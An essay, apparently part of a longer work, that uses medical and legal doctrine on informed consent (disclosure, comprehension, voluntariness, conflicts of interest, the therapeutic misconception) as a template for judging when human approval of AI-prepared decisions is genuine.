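# Informed consent as a template for human approval of AI-shaped decisions

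## What makes consent valid

Many decisions are now AI-shaped, meaning that a human formally makes them but an AI system has prepared a large part of the options, the information or the preferences behind them. For example, a bank clerk approves a credit refusal that an AI system drafted, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) asks a programmer for permission to delete some files. What must be true for the human's approval to be valid?

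Medicine and law have spent a century working out when permission is real. They require informed consent, which is permission from a competent person who has heard and understood what matters to the decision and whom nobody else controls. Surgeons need it before they operate, and researchers before they enrol a subject. Doctors and judges have long experience of people signing forms without giving real permission, and have had to find ways to tell the difference. The same problem arises with the approver, the human whose yes or no an AI-shaped decision formally depends on. Her approval is genuine if it does what others believe it does, and nominal if it exists only in form.

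### Five elements and one operation

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986) observe in the chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that there may be more agreement on this list than on any other topic in the field.

When a surgeon proposes to remove a woman's gallbladder because her gallstones keep causing her pain, disclosure means telling her what the operation involves, what can go wrong, and what is likely to happen if she waits. He need not tell her everything, only what is material, meaning whatever a reasonable person in her position, or she in particular, would consider significant. Courts moved to judging materiality from the patient's point of view in *Canterbury v Spence* and *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*. The chance of a second operation is material,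 but the make of the instruments probably isn't.

Comprehension means that the patient understands what the surgeon tells her. If she nods through the explanation believing that he will remove the stones and leave the gallbladder, she has not understood, even though the surgeon has disclosed the plan. Competence, which lawyers and doctors often call capacity, is her ability to make this decision at this time. She may have it in the clinic on Monday and lack it on Tuesday night, when she is feverish and heavily dosed with morphine. Voluntariness means that nobody controls her choice through coercion or manipulation. For example, her husband has not threatened her, and the surgeon has not hidden the option of waiting.

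Then she says "go ahead", but Faden and Beauchamp argue that a patient can go along with a plan without authorizing it. They compare such a patient to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. A patient authorizes a plan when she uses whatever right or power she has in the situation to give another person the right to act, and takes on some of the responsibility for what that person does. The woman with gallstones has to know that she is doing this, and mean to do it.

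Doctors have tended to overlook the patient's role in authorizing treatment. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) cites a 1982 poll that asked American physicians what the term meant to them. Only 26 percent indicated that it had something to do with the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and in a related question only 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Most seem to have thought it meant explaining things to the patient. In the same survey, 21 percent of respondents from the public said they had no understanding of the term at all.

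Disclosure is the most dispensable item on the list. If the woman with gallstones were a surgeon who had removed hundreds of gallbladders, she could give well-informed consent without anyone telling her anything. Disclosure matters because most patients cannot understand what they are agreeing to without it, but a rule that measures only disclosure can be satisfied even when the patient doesn't understand.

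### How the doctrine came about

For most of its history, medicine had no doctrine of informed consent. *History of Informed Consent*, a companion encyclopedia entry, describes a tradition from the Hippocratic writings to the American Medical Association's 1847 code in which physicians managed information for the patient's good, lying if necessary.

Legal accounts of consent usually start with *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), in which a patient sued a hospital after a surgeon operated without consent. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". The hospital still won, because the court held that a charitable hospital was not liable to a patient for the surgeon's act. Cardozo's sentence requires consent but doesn't address how much the patient must know. Later courts kept quoting it, and self-determination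 became the main legal justification for consent. Some scholars think the case never deserved this influence. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025) adds material from the hospital's archive that suggests another reading of the case.

The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a list of ten principles for research on human beings, came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. Its first principle makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". It also requires that the subject have legal capacity, be free to choose, and know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision, and that the experimenter tell the subject what is involved. The principle therefore contained nearly all the elements of informed consent before the term existed.

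The phrase arrived ten years later, in California. Martin Salgo, aged 55, woke up with paralysed legs the day after doctors at Stanford had injected a contrast fluid into his aorta in order to X-ray it. Two of them admitted that they had not fully explained the dangers. As Justice Bray recounts in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), a jury awarded Salgo $250,000 and the trial court reduced the sum to $213,355. The appeal court reversed the verdict because of legal errors, according to *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy*, but its opinion brought "informed consent" into the law. The judges presented the duty to disclose risks and alternatives as a logical extension of the old duty to tell patients what a treatment was. *History of Informed Consent* treats it as something new, and that seems right: a court could now ask whether a consent was adequately informed,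 where before it had asked only whether there was one. (The two opinions that gave the doctrine its principle and its name both went against the patient.)

Research was slower to require consent. In 1963 a cancer researcher had live cancer cells injected into twenty-two patients at a Brooklyn hospital without anyone telling them what the injections contained. Since the early 1930s, the US Public Health Service had been observing untreated syphilis in African-American men who did not know the name or nature of their disease, and the government did not appoint a panel to review the study until 1972. In response, a US national commission on research with human subjects issued the Belmont Report in 1979. The report based consent on respect for persons and named its elements as information, comprehension and voluntariness, a list bioethicists still cite.

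### Real authorizations and effective ones

Faden and Beauchamp argue that people have used "informed consent" to mean two different things. One is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. The other is effective consent, which satisfies an institution's rules, whatever they are. A hospital may require a witness, a one-day wait or a signature on a particular form. Such rules govern the behaviour of the person who asks for consent, largely because an institution can monitor that behaviour more easily than it can monitor what a patient understands.

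Effective consent and authorization can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed consent form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the actual patient did not. A patient whom nobody had informed had also validly consented if a reasonable person, properly informed, would have consented, so consent could be effective without any authorization from the patient.

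In the opposite case, nineteen-year-old twins Carol and Martie are in a car crash, and Martie, who was born with one kidney, urgently needs a transplant. Carol has expected this for years. She talks it through with the transplant team and with friends, then agrees to donate. But the legal age for consenting to surgery in their state is twenty-one, and their parents, who were in Nepal, are furious that nobody consulted them and decide to sue. Carol's decision was about as autonomous as such decisions get, but it was not effective consent because she was under the legal age.

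The psychiatrist Jay Katz called the courts' version of informed consent a "cruel hoax", a mere duty to warn that had replaced the patient's part in the decision. Faden and Beauchamp judge institutions less harshly. They hold that autonomous authorization should be the benchmark for the rules. On their view, other things being equal, the better of two sets of rules produces more autonomous authorizations, excludes fewer of them (such as Carol's), and admits fewer consents that were not autonomous (such as the North Carolina signatures). Faden and Beauchamp decline to name a percentage that would make a set of rules acceptable. They also allow that cost, efficiency and the welfare of patients can justify looser rules, but they put the burden of proof on whoever defends those rules.

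This way of scoring rules applies to AI-shaped decisions with little change. A company that records a click on "approve" has a rule for effective approval. Whether the person clicking understands what the system is about to do is a separate question, and it is possible to measure how often they do.

The unread consent form is probably the closest medical parallel to the unread approval prompt. In the chapter *Respect for Autonomy* of their textbook on biomedical ethics, Beauchamp and Childress consider a capable person who signs a consent form without reading it. They accept that in some settings she may be trusting her physician, and so autonomously authorizing the physician to proceed, but they deny that she has authorized the procedure, because she lacks material information about it. Someone who approves an AI agent's command without reading it is in a similar position. She may have made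 a real decision to trust the agent, but she has not decided on the command.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion

An authorization must also be free of substantial control by others. Because nobody decides anything free of influence, Faden and Beauchamp sort influences into persuasion, manipulation and coercion, a scheme that *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* (2025) still describes as a standard one. In *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare*, Osamor and Grady (2018) apply all three categories to the case of a woman deciding whether to have her breast reconstructed after a mastectomy, as her partner wants.

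If a woman's partner gives her reasons to have surgery, such as that her appearance matters a great deal to her and that she will feel more at ease, he persuades her, and the choice remains hers. If he credibly threatens to leave unless she has the operation, he coerces her, and the choice is no longer hers. Manipulation lies between the two and works through deception, hidden pressure or playing on a weakness. He might hint that he will find her less attractive without the surgery, or limit what he is willing to help pay for. Osamor and Grady think that a manipulated decision can still be autonomous enough, provided that she understands her options and knows that she can choose against his wishes. The case also shows how thin these lines are, since threatening to leave and refusing to pay both attach a consequence to her choice.

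Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, criticizes Faden and Beauchamp's scheme on two grounds. Its middle category is so wide that a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture counts as manipulating her students. Her more serious objection is that the scheme judges whether an influence is controlling partly by how hard it is to resist, and that test does not work for influences people never notice. If a doctor quotes an operation's survival rate and leaves out the mortality rate, the patient does not try to resist the framing because she does not know it is there. Blumenthal-Barby would instead ask whether the influence blocks or burdens options, whether the person is aware of it and of how it works, and how she would feel about it if she were. These questions are also better for AI-shaped decisions, since an approver sees the options a system presents but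 seldom the ones it dropped.

However, awareness of an influence cannot be the only test of valid consent. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* (2021) describes a patient, Betty, whose nurse exploits her confirmation bias to make her attend to medical evidence she would otherwise ignore. Betty does not notice the influence and could not have resisted it. She then weighs the evidence for herself and agrees to surgery. The paper concludes that her consent is valid because the nurse steered her into deliberating and left the decision open. One can accept this conclusion and still dislike what the nurse did. The case suggests asking whether an influence affected what the person looked at or what she concluded.

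Recommendations can also undermine valid consent. *Paternalistic persuasion* (2023) reports a revised scale, from work on public health communication, on which informing is the least controlling influence, followed by recommending and then persuading. An AI system that proposes an action is doing more than informing, and how controlling the proposal is depends on who receives it. Beauchamp and Childress describe a woman with an acute disc problem who wants to treat her back pain with a brace, as she has done successfully before. Her surgeon, who is eminent and the only one in her city suited to treat her, presses for an operation. He doesn't threaten her or lie to her, but when he asks her to sign, she is psychologically unable to refuse. Beauchamp and Childress classify this as a failure of competence on that occasion, but it could equally be a failure of voluntariness. The law of gifts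 and contracts has a separate doctrine, undue influence, for relationships in which one person has unchecked influence over another.

### Permission and checking

Everything so far concerns a person deciding about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the basic structure as one person consenting to another's doing something to her. Her consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong her. Without it, a substantial intervention in her body is impermissible, even when it would help her and her physicians recommend it.

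A bank clerk who approves an AI-drafted refusal of credit has a different role from a patient who consents to treatment. She waives no right of her own, and the applicant lives with the result. Her employer or the legislature has put her there to catch the system's errors and to keep a human in charge, so people judge her approval by the errors it catches.

A patient may refuse surgery for a bad reason, or because she has misunderstood the facts, and the surgeon still may not operate, because she has a right to be wrong about her own body. The clerk has no matching right to be wrong about the applicant. Faden and Beauchamp also accept that a patient could autonomously authorize her physician to make all her medical decisions. But if the clerk resolves to accept whatever the system proposes, her approval no longer serves as a check, even if she fully understands what she is doing and is under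 no pressure.

Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that a physician need only give the patient a fair chance to understand, and that her consent stands even if she neglects that chance. This is plausible when the patient bears the consequences of her own neglect, but much less plausible when a reviewer approves an AI-shaped decision without properly reading the application, because the consequences then fall on the applicant.

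The jobs of giving permission and checking for mistakes overlap. One old argument for informed consent is that it protects patients from overconfident doctors, since patients usually know their own interests better and care about them more. On that argument, the patient is a kind of check on the doctor. In medicine, a proxy can also consent for a patient who is unable to decide, and so exercises authority on someone else's behalf, as an approver often does. And a programmer who lets an AI agent delete files on her own computer is both giving permission over what is hers and looking for mistakes.

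A patient who does not understand a proposed treatment, or who cannot bring herself to refuse it, has not given valid consent. An approver in the same position is useless as a check for much the same reasons. But an approver can be informed, capable and free, and still miss the error. The value of consent law and ethics as a guide to human approval of AI systems therefore depends on how far the conditions for valid consent are also conditions for effective checking.

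## Disclosure: Canterbury v Spence and Montgomery v Lanarkshire

When American courts began to require doctors to disclose risks, most let the medical profession decide which ones. A doctor had to tell patients only what doctors in his community customarily told theirs. Canterbury v Spence, in the United States, and Montgomery v Lanarkshire, in the United Kingdom, rejected this professional standard and based the duty to disclose on what the patient needs to know.

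### A one percent risk of paralysis

In December 1958 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, began to have severe pain between his shoulder blades. William Spence, a neurosurgeon in Washington, suspected a ruptured disc and told him that he would have to undergo a laminectomy, which removes part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask what the operation involved. His mother, a widow with little money who lived in West Virginia, asked Spence by telephone whether the operation was serious, and he replied that it was no more serious than any other. She signed a consent form at the hospital after the operation.

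A day after the operation Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence operated again, which helped a little, but nine years later Canterbury still needed crutches and was incontinent. At the trial Spence put the risk of paralysis from a laminectomy at about one percent, even without a fall. He thought it was bad practice to tell patients about the risk, because it might deter them from surgery they needed or upset them enough to harm the results.

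The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide, but in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial. Judge Robinson, who wrote the opinion, doubted that doctors had any settled custom about disclosing risks. He feared that courts would mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of keeping quiet. He also thought that the decision to disclose is often not a medical one. A surgeon knows from his training how often a laminectomy paralyses people, but not whether a particular young man would rather put up with back pain than take the chance.

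Robinson therefore made materiality the test. A doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or ought to know it, would probably give the risk weight in deciding whether to have the treatment. The doctor must cover the hazards, the alternatives and what will probably happen if the patient does nothing, but need not mention every remote danger or those most people know about, such as infection. Materiality depends on both how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, so even a very small chance of death or serious disablement can be material. The court left a jury to decide whether the one percent risk in this case was material.

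The second jury found against Canterbury. According to *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, an obituary from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses, the jurors thought he had undermined his case by agreeing to a second operation after the first had left him partly paralysed. That seems a poor reason, because having just lost the use of his legs, he faced a very different choice than when he had a sore back. The appeal opinion also records that his mother signed the second form.

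### A nine percent risk that nobody mentioned

Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to produce babies with broad shoulders. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders are too wide to follow. Doctors and midwives can usually free the baby, but the mother may bleed heavily or tear badly. The risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm is about 0.2 percent, and the risk that the umbilical cord becomes trapped and causes cerebral palsy or death is below 0.1 percent.

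Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was large but did not mention shoulder dystocia. Montgomery said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, though she did not ask about specific risks. McLellan later testified that she did not raise the risk because the chance of grave harm was very small and because most women, if told, would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests.

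The obstetrician had decided to offer Montgomery a caesarean if she expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated 3.9 kilograms, but she had calculated this for a date five days before the planned delivery and had ignored the scan's 10 percent margin of error. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. His shoulders got stuck, and he was short of oxygen during the twelve minutes it took to deliver him. He has cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs and nerve damage that paralysed one arm, both of which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

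The Scottish courts ruled against Montgomery twice. They applied what English lawyers call the *Bolam* test, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. Two expert witnesses had supported McLellan's silence. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that *Bolam* was the wrong test for disclosure. Doctors who disclose less than their colleagues may have less respect for their patients' right to decide, and under the *Bolam* test that would count as a difference of medical opinion. Montgomery won £5.25 million, according to the New Law Journal's *End of "medical paternalism"* (2015).

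The Supreme Court's test of materiality has two limbs. Under the first, which is close to Robinson's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. Under the second, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to do so. The judges took the second limb from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, in which a woman blind in one eye had an operation that put her good eye at risk. Any reasonable person in her position would have cared about that risk, but the surgeon could also tell from her anxious questions that she in particular was worried about what could go wrong.

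The two limbs can require different disclosures when a patient's priorities are unusual. Suppose a man tells his surgeon that he dreads losing his sense of taste more than pain, and the operation carries a tiny risk of that loss. A reasonable person might not care about the risk, but under the second limb the surgeon must mention it. Robinson had considered requiring doctors to disclose whatever the actual patient would find significant, but rejected the idea because a doctor could hardly know what that was. The second limb avoids this problem by holding doctors only to what they know or ought to find out.

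The Supreme Court added that no percentage marks the point at which a risk becomes material. It also said that a doctor does not do her duty by bombarding a patient with technical detail, or by routinely demanding a signature. (Whether patients take in what doctors tell them is a separate problem.)

Materiality carries over well to the bank clerk who approves AI-drafted credit refusals. Under a professional standard, the system's builders would decide what she sees, based on what their industry usually displays. A materiality standard would instead require the bank to work out what a reasonable reviewer needs to judge the refusal. If the system took the applicant's income from a three-year-old record, the record's date would be material, even if no other bank shows it.

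### Whether disclosure would have changed the decision

To win damages, a patient must show that her doctor failed to disclose a material risk and that the risk materialized and harmed her. She must also show causation, meaning that she would have decided differently if she had known of the risk. Courts disagree about how to determine what she would have decided.

The D.C. Circuit chose an objective test, which asks what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with adequate information. Robinson did not want cases to depend on whether a jury believed the patient. By the time of trial, the patient has suffered the injury nobody warned him about, and his account of what he would have done is a guess influenced by hindsight and perhaps bitterness.

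The UK Supreme Court applied a subjective test, asking what Montgomery herself would probably have done. The lower courts had found that she would still have gone ahead with a vaginal delivery, but they had considered only how she would have reacted to the tiny risk of grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court considered how she would have reacted to the 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia. It had unusually strong evidence, because McLellan had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean if she had raised the risk. This was also McLellan's reason for not raising it, so her testimony helped to prove both that the risk was material and that not disclosing it had caused the harm.

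A patient can also fail the subjective test. In *Duce v Worcestershire*, an English case from 2018, a woman suffered permanent nerve pain after a hysterectomy and said that nobody had warned her of it. She had insisted on the operation and refused to consider other treatments, and the courts found that a warning would not have stopped her. (She also lost because gynaecologists did not know enough about the risk at the time.)

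The objective test is easier to apply, but it is hard to reconcile with the right it is meant to protect. Robinson wrote that a patient may decide for any reason that appeals to him. Yet under his causation test, a patient who would have refused for an eccentric reason recovers no damages if a prudent person would have agreed. The subjective test takes account of the patient's own reasons, but it relies on testimony that is often unreliable.

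Causation matters for damages, but it doesn't settle whether consent was informed. A patient who would have agreed anyway still agreed without knowing what she was agreeing to. For approvals of AI output, asking whether disclosure would have changed the decision is also useful because researchers can test it. They can give some reviewers a missing fact, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group approve.

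### When a doctor may stay silent

Both courts allow two exceptions to the duty to disclose. The first is for emergencies, when a doctor may treat a patient who is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide. Under Canterbury, the harm from waiting must be imminent and outweigh the dangers of the treatment, and the doctor should try to get a relative's consent if there is time.

The other exception is therapeutic privilege, which lets a doctor withhold a risk if telling the patient would seriously harm her health. Robinson had in mind patients too distraught at bad news to decide rationally. He warned that the privilege could "devour the disclosure rule itself" if courts let doctors use it whenever a patient might refuse treatment, and he required the doctor to produce evidence that it applied. Spence had no evidence that Canterbury was emotionally fragile. The UK Supreme Court likewise held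 that the exception did not cover McLellan's policy of withholding a risk to prevent requests for caesareans. If she thought a vaginal delivery was better, she could explain why and let Montgomery decide.

A patient may also choose not to hear the risks, and the doctor then need not disclose them, but a clerk who approves decisions about other people may not ignore a system's warnings. A designer who hides a system's error rate because reviewers would otherwise reject too much of its output is in much the same position as Spence and McLellan.

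### Who decides which alternatives to mention

*Montgomery* requires doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments as well as risks, but the judgment did not define "reasonable". The issue came up after the death of Neil McCulloch, 39, who went into a Scottish hospital in 2012 with chest pain, nausea and vomiting. Some tests were compatible with pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. On 3 April he told the cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, that he had no chest pain. She did not think an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen was appropriate for a patient without pain or a clear diagnosis, so she neither prescribed nor mentioned one. He went home on 6 April and died the next day after a cardiac arrest.

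In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a patient's family argued that his doctor should have told him a particular drug was an option. The medical experts disagreed about whether to give it to a patient who was not in pain. The UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the professional standard applies when a doctor decides which alternatives are reasonable. It gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. If a doctor judges that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, she need not mention the other six. She must discuss all four, including those she does not favour, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks.

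The family's barrister, Robert Weir, objected that a patient might never hear of a treatment that another responsible doctor would offer. The judges replied that his argument would require doctors to present treatments they considered clinically unsuitable. They also thought it would overload patients and leave doctors unsure of their duties (Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, 2024).

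Their reply is convincing when a drug would be dangerous to combine with the patient's other medicines, but less so when competent doctors disagree, as they did about McCulloch. Whether a doubtful benefit is worth the side effects depends partly on what the patient cares about, and courts gave that reason for no longer letting the medical profession decide which risks must be disclosed.

*McCulloch* bears closely on AI-shaped decisions because an AI system often narrows the options before the approver sees any of them. Some filtering is necessary, since an approver can't consider everything. The doctor in the judges' example could defend her shortlist by pointing to other competent doctors who would have dropped the same six treatments. A similar rule for AI systems would require people who know the field to support leaving out the options the system omits.

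### The adviser's own interests

A patient may also need to know about the person advising her. John Moore had hairy-cell leukaemia, and in October 1976 his physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. Moore signed the consent form. According to his later complaint, Golde had already arranged to take parts of the spleen for research. For the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to Los Angeles to give blood, bone marrow and other samples, which Golde told him were necessary for his health. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, he was told they had none. By then, the complaint alleged, Golde had developed a cell line from them. The university patented it, and a company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

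Moore sued, and in *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990) the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether he had a case if all this was true. The court rejected his claim that he still owned the cells, but it held that a physician must disclose research or financial interests unrelated to the patient's health if they may affect his medical judgment. Golde argued that research on cells already removed could not affect Moore's medical interests. The court answered that a doctor who already wants a patient's cells when he recommends an operation may give that wish some weight, perhaps without realizing it. Moore could therefore have a claim even if the operation was medically useful.

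Causation divided the judges here as well. The dissent argued that defendants could easily escape liability by showing that the patient would have had the operation anyway, as a man with leukaemia might well have done. Justice Broussard, who agreed with the majority on this part of the case, answered that it would be enough if Moore would have refused at least some of the procedures. The most obvious ones for him to refuse were those he travelled from Seattle to undergo.

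Under *Moore*, material information includes facts about the source of the recommendation as well as the treatment. By the same reasoning, someone who approves an AI system's choice of supplier should know whether the company that built the system earns a commission from that supplier.

### What disclosing a conflict does to advice

The Supreme Court of California conceded that disclosing a doctor's interests might distract a patient from the needs of her health. Experiments have since raised the concern that disclosure may also change how the adviser behaves. Whether disclosure works matters a great deal because, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*, it is part of virtually every policy on conflicts of interest.

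*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest. One participant advised another on how much money a jar of coins held. The guesser earned more the closer his guess was to the true amount, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the guess was high. Guessers did not discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict, and disclosure could make the advice more biased. An adviser who has disclosed her conflict may feel free to exaggerate because she has given fair warning. She may also exaggerate to make up for the discount she expects.

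Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both mechanisms, which psychologists call moral licensing and strategic exaggeration, in follow-up experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Participants who estimated house prices received much more inflated recommendations from advisers whose conflicts had been disclosed than from advisers whose conflicts stayed hidden, and again they did not correct enough for the inflation.

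Sunita Sah repeated this work in 2019, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists her attempt as successful in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. But she found little or no evidence that disclosure led the people receiving advice to give higher or less accurate estimates. The evidence that disclosure can worsen advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worsens the decisions people then make. In other experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure could make people more likely to follow advice. People trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because turning it down might look like an accusation of bias. Approvers who answer to a colleague or a manager could feel the same pressure.

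Some researchers reply that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce these effects outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker argue instead, in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and that disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), Deck and Tracy ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

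Evidence from real medical markets is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites evidence that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generics. A federal law of 2012 had little effect on the average payment from drug companies to doctors, but it concentrated larger payments on fewer doctors. These studies measure payments and prescriptions, so they do not show whether any patient made a better choice. They do suggest that disclosure affects the people who have to disclose, and that advisers may sometimes avoid conflicts of interest they expect to have to declare.

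For AI systems, the finding about insufficient discounting is more worrying than the one about moral licensing. Moral licensing requires an adviser with a conscience, though it could affect the people who build a system and put a warning on it. Insufficient discounting can occur whenever a person knows that advice may be biased but not by how much. For example, a clerk who knows that a system's recommendations lean towards refusal still has to guess how far to correct a particular one.

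### Telling patients about AI

If a doctor must disclose her own interests, perhaps she must also disclose that software helped form her recommendation. I. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, considered this question in 2020 and concluded that American doctors would generally not be liable for failing to disclose it. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) reports that he thought the case for a duty to disclose would be among the strongest where the physician lacks good reason to believe that the AI's recommendation is correct.

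The use of AI is not itself a risk of injury, so it does not fit easily among the risks that *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* require doctors to disclose. It fits better with *Moore*, as a fact about where the recommendation came from. It may also be material under *Montgomery*'s second limb if a patient has told her doctor that she distrusts such systems. But even a patient with a strong disclosure claim would struggle to prove causation, because she would have to show that she would have refused the treatment had she known about the software.

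Spector-Bagdady and London object to relying on disclosure when a tool is unproven. They accept that a reasonable patient would want to know that a diagnostic tool's accuracy is unproven. But they argue that a doctor with good reason to think a tool is faulty should not use it, even if the patient consents. They want health systems to establish that a tool is safe, effective and equitable before anyone considers asking patients for consent.

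They then separate tools that leave the patient a real choice from tools built into the clinic. A patient can decide whether to let a mental health chatbot screen her for depression before she books a therapist. She usually cannot opt out of software that scans every patient's record for signs of sepsis, any more than she can choose how the hospital sterilizes its operating rooms. Mentioning the sepsis software in a long admission form would give her no choice, because she must sign the form to get treatment, and she would probably not read it.

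This argument applies even more strongly to approvers. A patient can at least bring her own values to a decision about treatment. A clerk learns something useful when her employer warns her that a system often makes mistakes, but neither the warning nor her signature makes the system fit to use on applicants.

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, examine systems whose output leads to action without requiring a clinician's review. They describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read chest X-rays at sites without a trained reader. In an early validation study, the software scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the sick from the healthy. Brown and Yamoah write that patients do not learn that software read their X-rays or how often it errs, and have no formal way to ask for a human check. They find similar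 gaps in eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia and in chatbots that triage patients by mobile phone in Ghana. They add that the national AI strategies of Tanzania and Zambia contain nothing that would close these gaps.

They propose that patients should know when an autonomous system is acting on them, that a human should always be able to override it, and that explanations should suit the people who receive them. Their evidence comes from validation studies and deployment documents, and they acknowledge that no systematic study has examined what patients in the region understand about these systems. The proposal is also limited by the shortage of radiologists that led these clinics to adopt the software. A patient who learns that a machine read her X-ray can refuse to rely on the result, but there may be no radiologist to read it instead.

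## Comprehension: what patients and research subjects understand

A doctor can disclose every material fact, and the patient may still misunderstand what she has agreed to. This can happen even when she has the ability to understand, which is part of capacity. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in clinical trials, where they can compare what subjects believe with the written protocol and consent form.

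### The therapeutic misconception

In ordinary care, a doctor chooses a drug because she thinks it will suit the patient, and changes the dose if it doesn't. In a trial, researchers often assign drugs at random. Some subjects may get a placebo, an inactive substitute, and often neither the subjects nor their doctors know who is getting what. The protocol may also fix the dose and forbid other medicines. These rules make the results more reliable, but they limit how far doctors can adapt treatment to each patient.

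In the early 1980s the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues Loren Roth and Charles Lidz began interviewing patients who had joined psychiatric research. Many believed that the researchers were choosing their treatment for their benefit. The three called this belief the therapeutic misconception.

Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, an account of a lecture Appelbaum gave in 2021, describes a 25-year-old college-educated woman in a study that compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She explained the purpose of the study, listed the three groups and mentioned that assignment was random. When the interviewer asked how her own medication would be selected, she had no idea, and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She correctly defined "random" as a lottery, but after thinking aloud, she decided that the researchers were not using one in this study.

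This woman would probably have scored well on a quiz about the consent form. She knew the facts about the study but did not apply them to herself. In *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues describe the general problem as trouble appreciating what joining a trial means for one's own care.

She was not unusual. In 1987 Appelbaum, Roth and colleagues reported on 88 participants in psychiatric research. Sixty percent did not know that assignment was random, and 44 percent did not realize they might get a placebo. Half thought their dose would be adjusted to their clinical needs, and 40 percent expected those needs to determine which group they joined.

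Some researchers replied that one should expect this of psychiatric patients. Lidz, Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso therefore looked at trials of all kinds, between 1998 and 2000. Grisso (2002), in *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception*, explains how they did it. They recruited people who had just agreed to join one of 44 trials at two academic medical centres, for conditions including cancer, depression, heart disease and arthritis. Most interviews took place on the day the person consented, and they usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer began with open questions, such as what had led the person to sign up, because more specific questions might give away that the treatment was part of a research project. (Some participants turned out not to know this.)

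Scorers then read each whole interview for two beliefs. The first was that the researchers would adapt treatment to the person's needs in ways the trial's design ruled out. The second was an expectation of benefit that was medically impossible or inconsistent with the design. Simply expecting some benefit did not count. *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* reports that 31 percent of the 225 people in the final sample held the first belief, 51 percent held the second, and 62 percent held at least one. The sample was well educated, with an average of 14 years of schooling.

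In 2012 the group tested a ten-item questionnaire that could replace the long interviews. Psychiatric News reports that about half of the roughly 200 trial subjects showed signs of the misconception. Thirty-five percent misunderstood the benefits, 24.5 percent thought treatment would be tailored to them, and 15 percent misunderstood the purpose of the study.

### Hope, error and badly worded questions

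Some of these people may have understood more than their answers suggest. A dying patient who is asked what a trial is for and answers "to help me" could be mistaken about the purpose of research, or he could be explaining why he joined. *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* describes an experiment that tested whether people take the question to be about their own reasons for joining. When 98 patients got a follow-up question about how they had interpreted the first one, only 12 percent definitely had the misconception, compared with 68 percent in a similar group without the follow-up. About a quarter of the 98 were unclear about what they were being asked, so the true rate could be higher than 12 percent.

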